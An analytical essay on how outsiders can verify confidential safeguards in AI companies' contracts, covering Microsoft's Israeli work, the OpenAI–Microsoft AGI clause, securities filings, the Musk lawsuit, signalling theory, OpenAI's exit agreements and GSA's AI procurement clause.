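Outsiders raised another case on 7 December 2026, when The Rights Forum, a Dutch advocacy group, and the corporate watchdog Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, they rely on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. Citing technical logs, the groups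 say Microsoft servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer run the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions. The same day a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its Israeli contracts, which Tech Justice Law announced in *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). A permit system differs from a store of intercepted calls, and Microsoft may conclude that its terms allow it. It is unclear whether the whistleblower tried the company's internal channel first.

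## OpenAI and Microsoft: a commercial safeguard traced through filings and lawsuits

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI placed the limit on Microsoft, whereas its terms with the Israeli ministry limited the ministry as its customer. For years OpenAI told the public that its licences to Microsoft excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most jobs better than people can. It presented the exclusion as protection for its charitable mission. FOIA doesn't cover a contract between two companies unless a federal agency has a copy. Outsiders took almost seven years to piece the clause together from news reports, company announcements and a lawsuit.

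### How the clause was said to work

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in its new profit-making arm, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the company's public wording from that announcement onwards. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI's web page on corporate structure gave the nonprofit's board the final say on when the company had attained AGI, and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

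If OpenAI's board had declared in 2024 that a new model was AGI, Microsoft, its largest investor, could have kept selling products built on older models but would have had no right to the new one. The nonprofit could then have decided who used the new model and for what.

That would have been a substantial protection, if the board was willing to use it. Declaring AGI would have meant a fight with Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computers. The board might also have had a selfish reason to declare it, since threatening to do so was useful in negotiations. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

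### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported a very different definition of AGI, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had distributed to investors.

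OpenAI's public description was only partly accurate. The licence still excluded AGI, but "AGI" no longer meant what the charter said, and OpenAI's website did not disclose the change. A system might outperform people at most work and still be unable to earn $100 billion, perhaps because rivals sold something similar for less, while one well short of human ability might earn that much from advertising. The board's "final say" also looked weaker if it had to wait for a financial threshold.

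Later court evidence fits the reported figure. GeekWire reported that at trial in May 2026, a lawyer questioned Microsoft's Satya Nadella about a January 2023 memo to the company's board that projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the court papers and a weaker source, breaks the $92 billion into target returns of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion on the three main investments. Other early investors could account for the rest of the $100 billion.

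A footnote in the memo also described a 20 per cent annual increase starting in 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. No published wording shows whether the definition of AGI followed the investors' maximum profits as they grew. If it did, the threshold would have risen every year, from $92 billion for Microsoft's share alone to about $191 billion after four increases.

### From an exclusion to a licence through 2032

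The companies rewrote the arrangement twice. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI posted the same announcement of the first rewrite on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced the second on 27 April 2026.

| If OpenAI reached AGI | Before October 2025, as OpenAI described it | October 2025 announcement | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
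| Microsoft's rights to the new models | None | Continue through 2032 | Continue through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | None | End on verification or in 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusivity | Did not cover AGI | Ends | Licence already non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms did not cover AGI | End on verification | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |

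The October revision removed the main protection. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that neither company defined. The companies disclosed this, so anyone who read the list of changes could see that the old public description was no longer accurate. But they put it in a list of 11 bullet points, under an introduction about preserving "key elements" of the partnership.

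The expert panel mostly protected Microsoft, not the public. Declaring AGI would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusivity, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early, and the panel could stop that. If OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, nothing in the announcement allowed the panel to act on its own. The companies also did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them.

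OpenAI gave up the exclusion when it needed Microsoft's consent to convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 shows that Microsoft's first investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", and a Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered the conversion. Microsoft was therefore well placed to demand the AGI change in return for its consent, but this evidence doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI said the clause was meant to protect all of humanity, but the public had no say in whether the two companies kept it.

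On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their terms had not changed, including the definition of AGI and the process for determining it. The statement may well have been accurate, but it was out of date within two months, because an April amendment had OpenAI pay Microsoft its share of revenue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also described it as gone.

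They are probably right about everything that mattered commercially. But the April announcement covers Microsoft's licence for "models and products" without mentioning AGI or the separate rights to research methods. Those rights might still end if the panel verifies AGI before 2030. Nadella seemed to expect no loss of access. He told investors that Microsoft had OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*.

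### What Microsoft had to file

Microsoft is publicly traded, so an outsider can look for the contract in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Item 601 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to file their material contracts as exhibits, with a large exception for contracts made in the ordinary course of business. A company must file an ordinary-course contract only in certain cases, such as when its business substantially depends on it. The rule's examples include a contract to sell the major part of the company's output and a licence on which the business depends to a material extent. A company that signs a material agreement outside the ordinary course normally has four business days to report it on Form 8-K and summarise the main terms.

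A company can redact a term from an exhibit without asking permission first if the term is not material and the company treats it as confidential. It must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask for the full text and challenge the redactions. In principle this is better for readers than FOIA, whose exemption for business secrets has no materiality test. But the SEC's test is whether a term matters to investors, and a ban on surveillance might be of great public importance without affecting earnings.

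Microsoft had evidently not filed the early OpenAI contracts. Almost two years after the companies signed the 2023 agreement, The Information described it as undisclosed, and the public first saw the 2019 contract as a trial exhibit. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, but outsiders did not learn of this until January 2023.

The likely explanation is Microsoft's size. Its revenue in the year to June 2026 was $331.8 billion. OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of that, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*, or about 7 per cent, which is far from the major part of its sales. But OpenAI accounted for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI sales, and Microsoft builds its Copilot products on OpenAI's models, so an investor could reasonably argue that its agreement with OpenAI is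 a licence on which the business depends. Military contracts fall much further short of the threshold. One worth $200 million, the ceiling of each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards, would equal 0.06 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue.

Microsoft told investors little about the AGI terms. In October 2025 it attached the announcement to a Form 8-K, under an item for information that a company wants to share with all investors at once. The exhibit had the same text as the blog post, so it added no contract language. It was also "furnished" rather than filed (Microsoft, 2025), which exposes a company to less liability, although the general ban on securities fraud still applies. Nine months later, the management overview in Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), included one short paragraph on the partnership, which mentioned both revisions and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual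 property, but not AGI.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, can cover private contracts, internal memos and text messages. Most of the material stays confidential until someone files it as evidence or shows it to a jury, and even then a judge may seal trade secrets.

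Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf, 2024) reports that his 2024 complaint asked the court to rule on whether GPT-4 and later models were AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. A ruling would have been the first interpretation of the clause by anyone other than the two companies.

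The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury in Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI. The issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge had also left it to the jury, in an earlier ruling, to decide whether Microsoft helped.

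Still, this was the best evidence outsiders have had on the clause. The 36-page contract from 2019 became a public exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), techyes' copy of a trial update from The Verge, quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the charter's almost word for word. OpenAI had therefore described this part of the 2019 deal accurately. The exhibit neither confirms nor refutes the $100 billion test, which The Information attributed to the 2023 agreement.

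Nadella then confirmed the exclusion under oath. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) reports his testimony that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring added those rights. His testimony is credible partly because it helped the other side. Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Microsoft had gained increasing control over the technology, and the added rights were an example.

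The clause relied on OpenAI's board to declare AGI against Microsoft's interests. Discovery also revealed that Microsoft, the company with the most to lose from a declaration, had helped vet candidates for that board. Outsiders had not known to ask about this and could not have learned it from the contract. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, he asked Microsoft's executives about possible new directors while negotiating his return. Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the games executive Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. A candidate Nadella suggested later joined the board. According to GeekWire, he testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Microsoft had no vote.

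In a lawsuit, outsiders see the evidence that the parties have chosen. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents in January 2026, called them a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The public could read the 2019 definition only after the companies had given Microsoft rights to models beyond AGI. Making the evidence public also took a plaintiff with a grievance, a great deal of money and enough of a legal stake to get to trial.

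Shareholders can sometimes start such a case instead. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that investors sued Microsoft's leaders in August 2026, alleging that they had promoted the company's AI products and its OpenAI partnership while the company broke copyright law and fell behind its rivals. The allegations do not concern the AGI clause. Federal law generally pauses discovery in securities-fraud suits until a judge decides whether to dismiss them, so a weak case may produce no documents.

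### What a prospectus can establish

When a company first offers shares to the public, it must give investors a prospectus, which is part of the registration statement it files with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, although directors and underwriting banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Lawyers therefore check a prospectus line by line, and a specific claim in one deserves more trust than the same claim from a spokesperson.

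The law protects investors' money, though. Buyers can recover at most their loss measured from the offer price, and the company owes nothing for any part of a fall in the share price that it proves had another cause. If a prospectus wrongly stated that a small military contract banned surveillance, and the share price never moved, the company would owe nothing under section 11. The people under surveillance could sue under that section only if they had bought shares.

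These limits apply to Anthropic's 2026 prospectus. SEC rules require a company to describe its main risks and material lawsuits, and the Pentagon dispute qualifies as both because of the revenue at stake. But the underlying contract is probably too small to fall under the filing rule. An SEC rule also bars companies from putting classified information in a registration statement, so investors would not find the terms of classified work there even if those terms were material.

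A statement about Anthropic's usage policies would not show what restrictions its signed contracts contain, just as Google's assurances about Nimbus did not show what that contract said. "Our government contracts prohibit mass surveillance" would be a claim about the contracts themselves, and investors could sue over it if it were false and material. A warning that customers might misuse the models commits a company to very little, because it is true whether or not the company's contracts are strict. Readers can also compare Anthropic's claims to investors about monitoring with the court record, in which the company maintained that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

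## How much each kind of evidence is worth

Outsiders learned about the seven safeguards in different ways, from a company's own excerpts to a judge's findings. The table grades what they can now say about each restriction. An answer is established if papers or statements from both parties support it, or if a party conceded it against its own interest. It is contested if it rests on one side or one source, or if people who know the contract disagree about it. An established answer may still be that the safeguard doesn't work.

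| Case and main evidence | Does the clause exist? | What does it say? | Who interprets and enforces it? | Can a breach be seen and stopped? | Has it changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Pentagon: published excerpts | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Unknown |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon: released records | Contested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon: court records | Established | Unknown | Contested | Established: neither | Unknown |
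| Google and the Pentagon: anonymous source | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Unknown |
| Google, Amazon and Israel: leaked papers | Established | Established | Established: mostly the customer | Established: hardly | Unknown |
| Microsoft and Israel: enforcement | Established | Contested | Established: Microsoft | Established: stopped, after journalists found it | Contested |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: filings and lawsuits | Established until October 2025 | Contested | Contested | Unknown | Unknown |

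Only ten of the 35 answers are established, and four of those concern Project Nimbus, where the leaked papers came from both sides of the deal. Even for Nimbus, the grade for wording is generous, because it covers the public Acceptable Use Policy but not the adjusted terms of service, which are still secret.

The last column is almost empty because outsiders can't tell whether a clause changed a customer's conduct. They would have to know both what the customer did and what it would have done without the clause. Microsoft's case is the partial exception, since the Israeli unit apparently moved its recordings when it expected to lose the service, but that doesn't show whether the unit listened to fewer calls.

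Evidence that a clause exists doesn't always show its exact wording. OpenAI has published exact sentences, but only the company vouches for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's two bans had always been in the military policy, but did not quote them. Neither source is therefore enough for a reader to establish how the company's ban would apply to purchased location data.

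Outsiders can also establish more easily that a provider lacks control than that it has some. Google's staff told their own executives that the company would see little of what Israel did, and the US government, which ran the systems holding Claude, stopped disputing that Anthropic had no access to them. OpenAI's claim to have working controls on classified networks may be just as true, but only its own staff and its customer could confirm it.

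The government records were the least useful for these questions, although they look the most official. They revealed a good deal about what the companies agreed to build, but the government had blacked out the section on oversight. The best-documented cases also involve a lawsuit, a leak or a scandal. Outsiders learn little about a contract when both parties are satisfied with it, so the cases they know most about may not be typical.

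### Cheap talk

A spokesperson can say that a contract contains a safeguard just as easily whether the safeguard is strong, weak or imaginary. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender tells them. In the model, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. The receiver can learn more from the message when the two sides want similar things.

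Suppose safeguards range in strength from 0 to 1, with every strength equally likely. The public wants its trust to match the strength, while each company wants 0.1 more trust than its safeguard deserves. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust the public gives. The most informative outcome then has two messages. Companies below 0.3 admit that their safeguards are weak, and the public gives them the average for that group, 0.15. Companies above 0.3 all claim strong safeguards and get their group's average, 0.65. The dividing line is 0.3 because a company there wants trust of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

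In this example, a company can truthfully say "our safeguards are strong" about anything from 0.3 to 1. If companies wanted 0.25 more trust than they deserved, the 0.3 cutoff would fall to zero and the public would learn nothing from their statements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that messages can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, and reveal nothing when their interests are directly opposed. AI companies are in between, because they share the public's wish to avoid a surveillance scandal but also want to keep customers, staff and military business.

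### Signals that cost something

A costly action can be more informative than a statement, but the cost alone is not enough. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell able applicants from others before hiring them. In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to those with less. After paying for 1.5 units, an able worker is left with 1.25 and any other worker with 0.5, while either would get 1 with no education. Only able workers therefore gain by studying, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the course taught nothing useful.

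Spence's critical assumption was that education is more costly for less productive workers than for more productive ones. If it were equally costly for both groups, they would choose the same amount of it, and employers would learn nothing from it. A press statement doesn't meet Spence's condition, because a company with an empty clause can issue one as easily as a company with a firm clause.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its bans is some evidence that it cares about them. Refusing would probably have done an indifferent company more net harm, because a company whose staff and founders cared about the bans would also have been hurt by giving in. But either kind of company could have gained good publicity by refusing, which makes the evidence weaker.

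Microsoft's cutoff of the Israeli unit is a better example, because the cost of cutting off a customer depends on the contract. A provider whose terms allow suspension loses the revenue, but one bound by terms like those reported for Nimbus would also face a lawsuit and heavy penalties. So when a provider suspends a military customer and the customer brings no claim, outsiders have good reason to think the contract allowed it.

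### Why silence does not prove bad terms

If a company had excellent terms, it would presumably publish them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a formal model of this reasoning, in which buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman independently reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose ten companies have contracts that deserve different grades, from 1 to 10. If none of them publishes, the public assumes each contract deserves the average, 5.5, so the companies with grades of 6 and above publish to get the credit they deserve. The unpublished contracts now average 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 publish. The average falls to 2, so the company with a 3 publishes, and then the company with a 2 does the same. Only the company with the worst contract stays silent, so the public can safely treat silence as an admission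 that the contract is bad.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind the result: the market knows that the manager has the information, and the manager loses nothing by disclosing it. The first assumption holds well enough here, since a company knows what it signed, but the second often fails. Publishing a contract may be a crime if it is classified, its terms may let the customer block publication, and a company that publishes without asking may lose the next contract.

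Suppose there are twenty companies, two at each grade from 1 to 10, and one of each pair is barred from publishing. Those ten stay silent whatever their grades. Of the other ten, the six with grades of 5 or higher publish and the four with lower grades stay silent. The silent companies then average about 4.6 out of 10, compared with 1 in the simple version. Some of them have the best contracts in the market, so outsiders can't tell from silence alone which companies have weak ones.

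Companies also sometimes keep quiet about good results even when nothing stops them from publishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene scores didn't display those scores. A strong reputation may make disclosure unnecessary, but that explanation is less likely to apply to an AI company whose users are protesting.

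The disclosure argument regains some force when a company has already published part of a contract. OpenAI published eight sentences, so the Pentagon evidently does not forbid all quotation. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. She then told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." In that reply she refused on principle, without claiming that secrecy law or the Pentagon prevented her from answering. A company that publishes a ban but leaves out its definitions should get less benefit of the doubt than one that cannot publish anything.

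The theory also assumes that whatever a company discloses is true and checkable. Outsiders can only partly check an excerpt, because its meaning may depend on a clause the company left out. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that the only way for OpenAI to clarify its position was to "release the contract".

### What a false statement can cost

In practice, lying usually has consequences for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) connects the two theories by assuming that larger lies hurt the sender more. The sender might face a random audit, have to falsify records, or simply dislike lying. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts what they hear, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than they were. The receiver can still work out the truth about senders with poor facts,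 but those with better facts all make claims at the top of the scale, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their red lines in almost the same words, although their contracts differed. In Kartik's model, people exaggerate less when they have more to lose by lying, so it helps to know what a company would lose by making a false statement about a safeguard.

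In the United States, a company that makes misleading claims about its safeguards could face a case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's policy statement (1983) sets out three tests for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, judged from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The commission presumes that express claims are material, but it generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the commission still applies these tests to AI.

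Suppose a company tells the public, "No customer may use our chatbot to watch Americans," but an unpublished clause lets one agency do so with purchased data. The statement is an express claim, so the commission would presume that it matters to buyers. The company could not defend itself by saying that the ban appears in the contract, because the commission looks at the overall impression. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. By contrast, "We are the most responsible company in AI" would probably count as harmless boasting.

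In a January 2024 post, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". They gave the example of a company that told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on, but left out that this was true only in some jurisdictions. A provider that describes its standard usage policy as if it covered every customer could be making the same mistake.

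Still, the FTC seems unlikely to bring a case about a military contract. Its staff were writing mainly about privacy promises to a company's own customers, and people under surveillance usually aren't customers. A subscriber who kept paying because of the announced ban would have a better claim to have been misled as a consumer. The FTC's attention has also shifted. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims, which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented as serving President Trump's goals for American AI. The commission would probably hesitate to accuse a supplier of misdescribing a contract with Trump's own military. Separately, a listed company that misdescribed a contract could be liable to its shareholders.

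Employees may be a greater deterrent. Some of a company's staff have read the contract, and an executive who lies about it risks one of them objecting. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, gave an example in a letter to Altman. Microsoft denied that it had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from OpenAI's safety board, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported the test and journalists asked about it.

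This deterrent works only if the people who know are free to talk, and fewer people know when a contract is classified. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former AI staff from going to the government, including Congress. Grassley's bill would protect those who do, and 22 groups signed a letter supporting it.

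### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, leaked documents let outsiders check OpenAI's account of another set of unpublished terms, those it gave to departing employees. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned that could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, according to a passage from her first article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

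Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that its exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Four days after the apology, Vox published company documents that were hard to reconcile with it. Kwon's signature was on a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled the equity. Several passages in those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale.

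Vox also found that when one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which holders of a private company's shares can sell them. He would have kept his equity without being able to sell it, and Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back equity would still have been accurate.

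The documents contradicted OpenAI's overall account more than any one statement in it. They badly damaged the impression that the leadership had discovered a stray provision by chance. But OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled vested equity, and nobody has shown otherwise. Altman might also have signed the incorporation papers without reading them closely, although OpenAI did not say so when Vox asked how the clauses got there. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles.

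The exit-agreement episode is a reason to give somewhat less weight to assurances from the same OpenAI leadership about terms it will not publish, and to look for what each assurance leaves open. But one episode is not enough to estimate how often a company misdescribes its contracts, and an exit agreement is very different from a military contract. OpenAI's denial about "minimal refusal rates" may still be right. Outsiders could check what OpenAI said about its exit agreements only because former employees had their own copies.

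### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine evidence of different strengths. It starts with the odds that a claim is true, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

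A restriction binds if the customer has a real duty under the contract and the provider could act on a breach it learned of. **The numbers in the example below are invented.** An outsider starts with a 50 per cent probability that a restriction binds, which is odds of 1 to 1.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the restriction binds | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
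|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement that the contract bans the use | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 55% |
| Published clause with a qualifier such as "intentionally" | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92 | 1.92 ÷ 2.92 = 66% |
| Provider cuts the customer off, citing its terms | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1.92 × 10 = 19.2 | 19.2 ÷ 20.2 = 95% |

The press statement barely changes the estimate because most companies would make it whether or not they had a binding restriction. Public enforcement is rare, but it changes the estimate a great deal because a provider without a binding restriction would be far less likely to take such action. In this example, nine out of ten providers with a binding restriction never enforce it publicly, perhaps because the customer behaves or because nobody notices a breach.

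The second row is the most debatable. A quoted clause is better than a paraphrase, since critics can examine it. But the customer may have insisted on the qualifier "intentionally" to leave room to ignore the ban. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card". Qualifiers also have a poor record in this field. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and when pressed added, "Not wittingly." Within months, documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the agency did so routinely, as The Intercept recalled in its article on OpenAI's wording.

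A sceptic might therefore think a qualified clause is twice as likely to appear when the restriction does not bind. The ratio is then 0.5, and publication lowers the sceptic's estimate from 55 per cent to 38 per cent. The same enforcement action would raise the sceptic's estimate to 86 per cent and the first reader's to 95 per cent, closing most of the gap created by their different readings of the wording.

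Each ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given. A company that has already announced a ban is under pressure to publish something, so the second row should compare only companies that have announced one. The result applies to only one contract. Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit should raise the estimated probability that Microsoft's terms bound the ministry, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's or Google's contract.

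### Counting one source once

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose an outlet reports a leak with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 50 per cent estimate to 75 per cent. Two more outlets then summarise that report. Someone who treats all three as independent multiplies 3 by 3 by 3, gets odds of 27 to 1, and concludes that the claim is 96 per cent likely to be true. The estimate should stay at 75 per cent, because the summaries would have appeared whether or not the source was correct.

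In the coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements, Quartz and Gizmodo both reported on the signatures, but both relied on the documents Vox had obtained. Repeated claims can also become more accusatory without any new evidence. Vox had written that the papers "complicate" the executives' account, while Quartz wrote that they suggested Altman did know.

CNBC viewed OpenAI's memo itself rather than just repeating Vox's report. Bloomberg's reporters also reviewed the memo for *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Together, the two reports make it very likely that OpenAI sent the memo. But because both rely on the same document, they do not double the support for what OpenAI wrote in it about its past conduct.

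The sources on Google's Pentagon deal are harder to count, because several outlets cited unnamed people who may or may not be the same person. A cautious reader can give the additional reports some weight, but much less than a second document. It is more useful to know how many people with separate access to the contract have described it. For Nimbus, they come from at least two groups, Google's staff and Israeli officials.

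### When nobody can look

Companies sometimes point out that nobody has reported a breach. How much this is worth depends on the chance that a breach would have come to light. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone would notice 20 per cent of breaches, tell an outsider about a quarter of those, and give a journalist enough to publish in 40 per cent of those cases. The chance that a breach would be publicly reported is then 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2 per cent.

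There will be no accurate report of a breach if the customer complies, and there will still be none 98 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The absence of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, and an outsider who began 50 per cent confident that the customer complies should move to 50.5 per cent. If breaches were accurately reported 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because an independent auditor read the logs, the ratio would be 5 and the outsider should move to 83 per cent.

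Anthropic's bans are close to the first situation, because the people who could see the prompts worked for the Pentagon or its contractors. Their silence is equally poor evidence of compliance and of a hidden breach. Even Microsoft, which had the recordings in its own data centres, missed them in its first review.

OpenAI's exit terms were in place for about five years before Vox reported on them. Employees who left in that time had read the agreement, and many had reason to resent it, but the agreement forbade them to mention it.

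## Ways to let outsiders check terms that stay confidential

OpenAI's exit terms became public because somebody leaked them. Lawful arrangements could give the same kind of information to the public, or to someone the public has reason to trust, while keeping prices, missions and security controls secret.

| Arrangement | Who reads the terms | Which questions it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
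| Public standard clause | Everyone | Whether a default term exists, what it says and who enforces it | The parties may change it in an unpublished order |
| Publication with redactions | Everyone, apart from the blacked-out parts | The same three, for one actual contract | The people with something to hide choose the redactions |
| Review by Congress or an inspector general | Officials with clearances | Potentially all five | The public has to trust a short conclusion |
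| Independent audit | The auditor | Whether anyone can see and stop a breach, and partly whether conduct has changed | The customer has to let the auditor in |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Nobody, until a document comes out | Whether that document is the signed one | It reveals nothing about the terms |
| Statute | Everyone | Whether a limit exists, what it says and who interprets it | It does not show whether anyone obeys it |

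### A standard clause that anyone can read

The General Services Administration (GSA) drafted its AI clause in public. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the vendor to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not require anyone to retrain a model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law-firm analysis, concluded that the ban was aimed at the system prompts, filters and use-case restrictions around the model. A vendor could apparently have kept a refusal that the model learned in training but not a filter that blocked the same request.

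The draft would also have made breaches harder for vendors to notice. Its "eyes off" rule would have let vendor staff read government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The government could have seen a log of each time they did, including any time an employee read the data to investigate suspected misuse by the government itself.

Outsiders could learn all this in March without a leak or a lawsuit, and many objected. In June GSA replaced the licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring. The new licence is better for vendors who want limits, but outsiders can learn less from it. They could understand "any lawful purpose" without seeing an order, but now they need the individual order to know what the licence permits. The March draft had a similar gap, because the parties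 could agree to revise the licence, the refusal ban and the data rules in each order.

After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, an agency policy that applies before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. These terms let the government check the vendor, but checking a red line on surveillance requires someone to check how the government uses the model.

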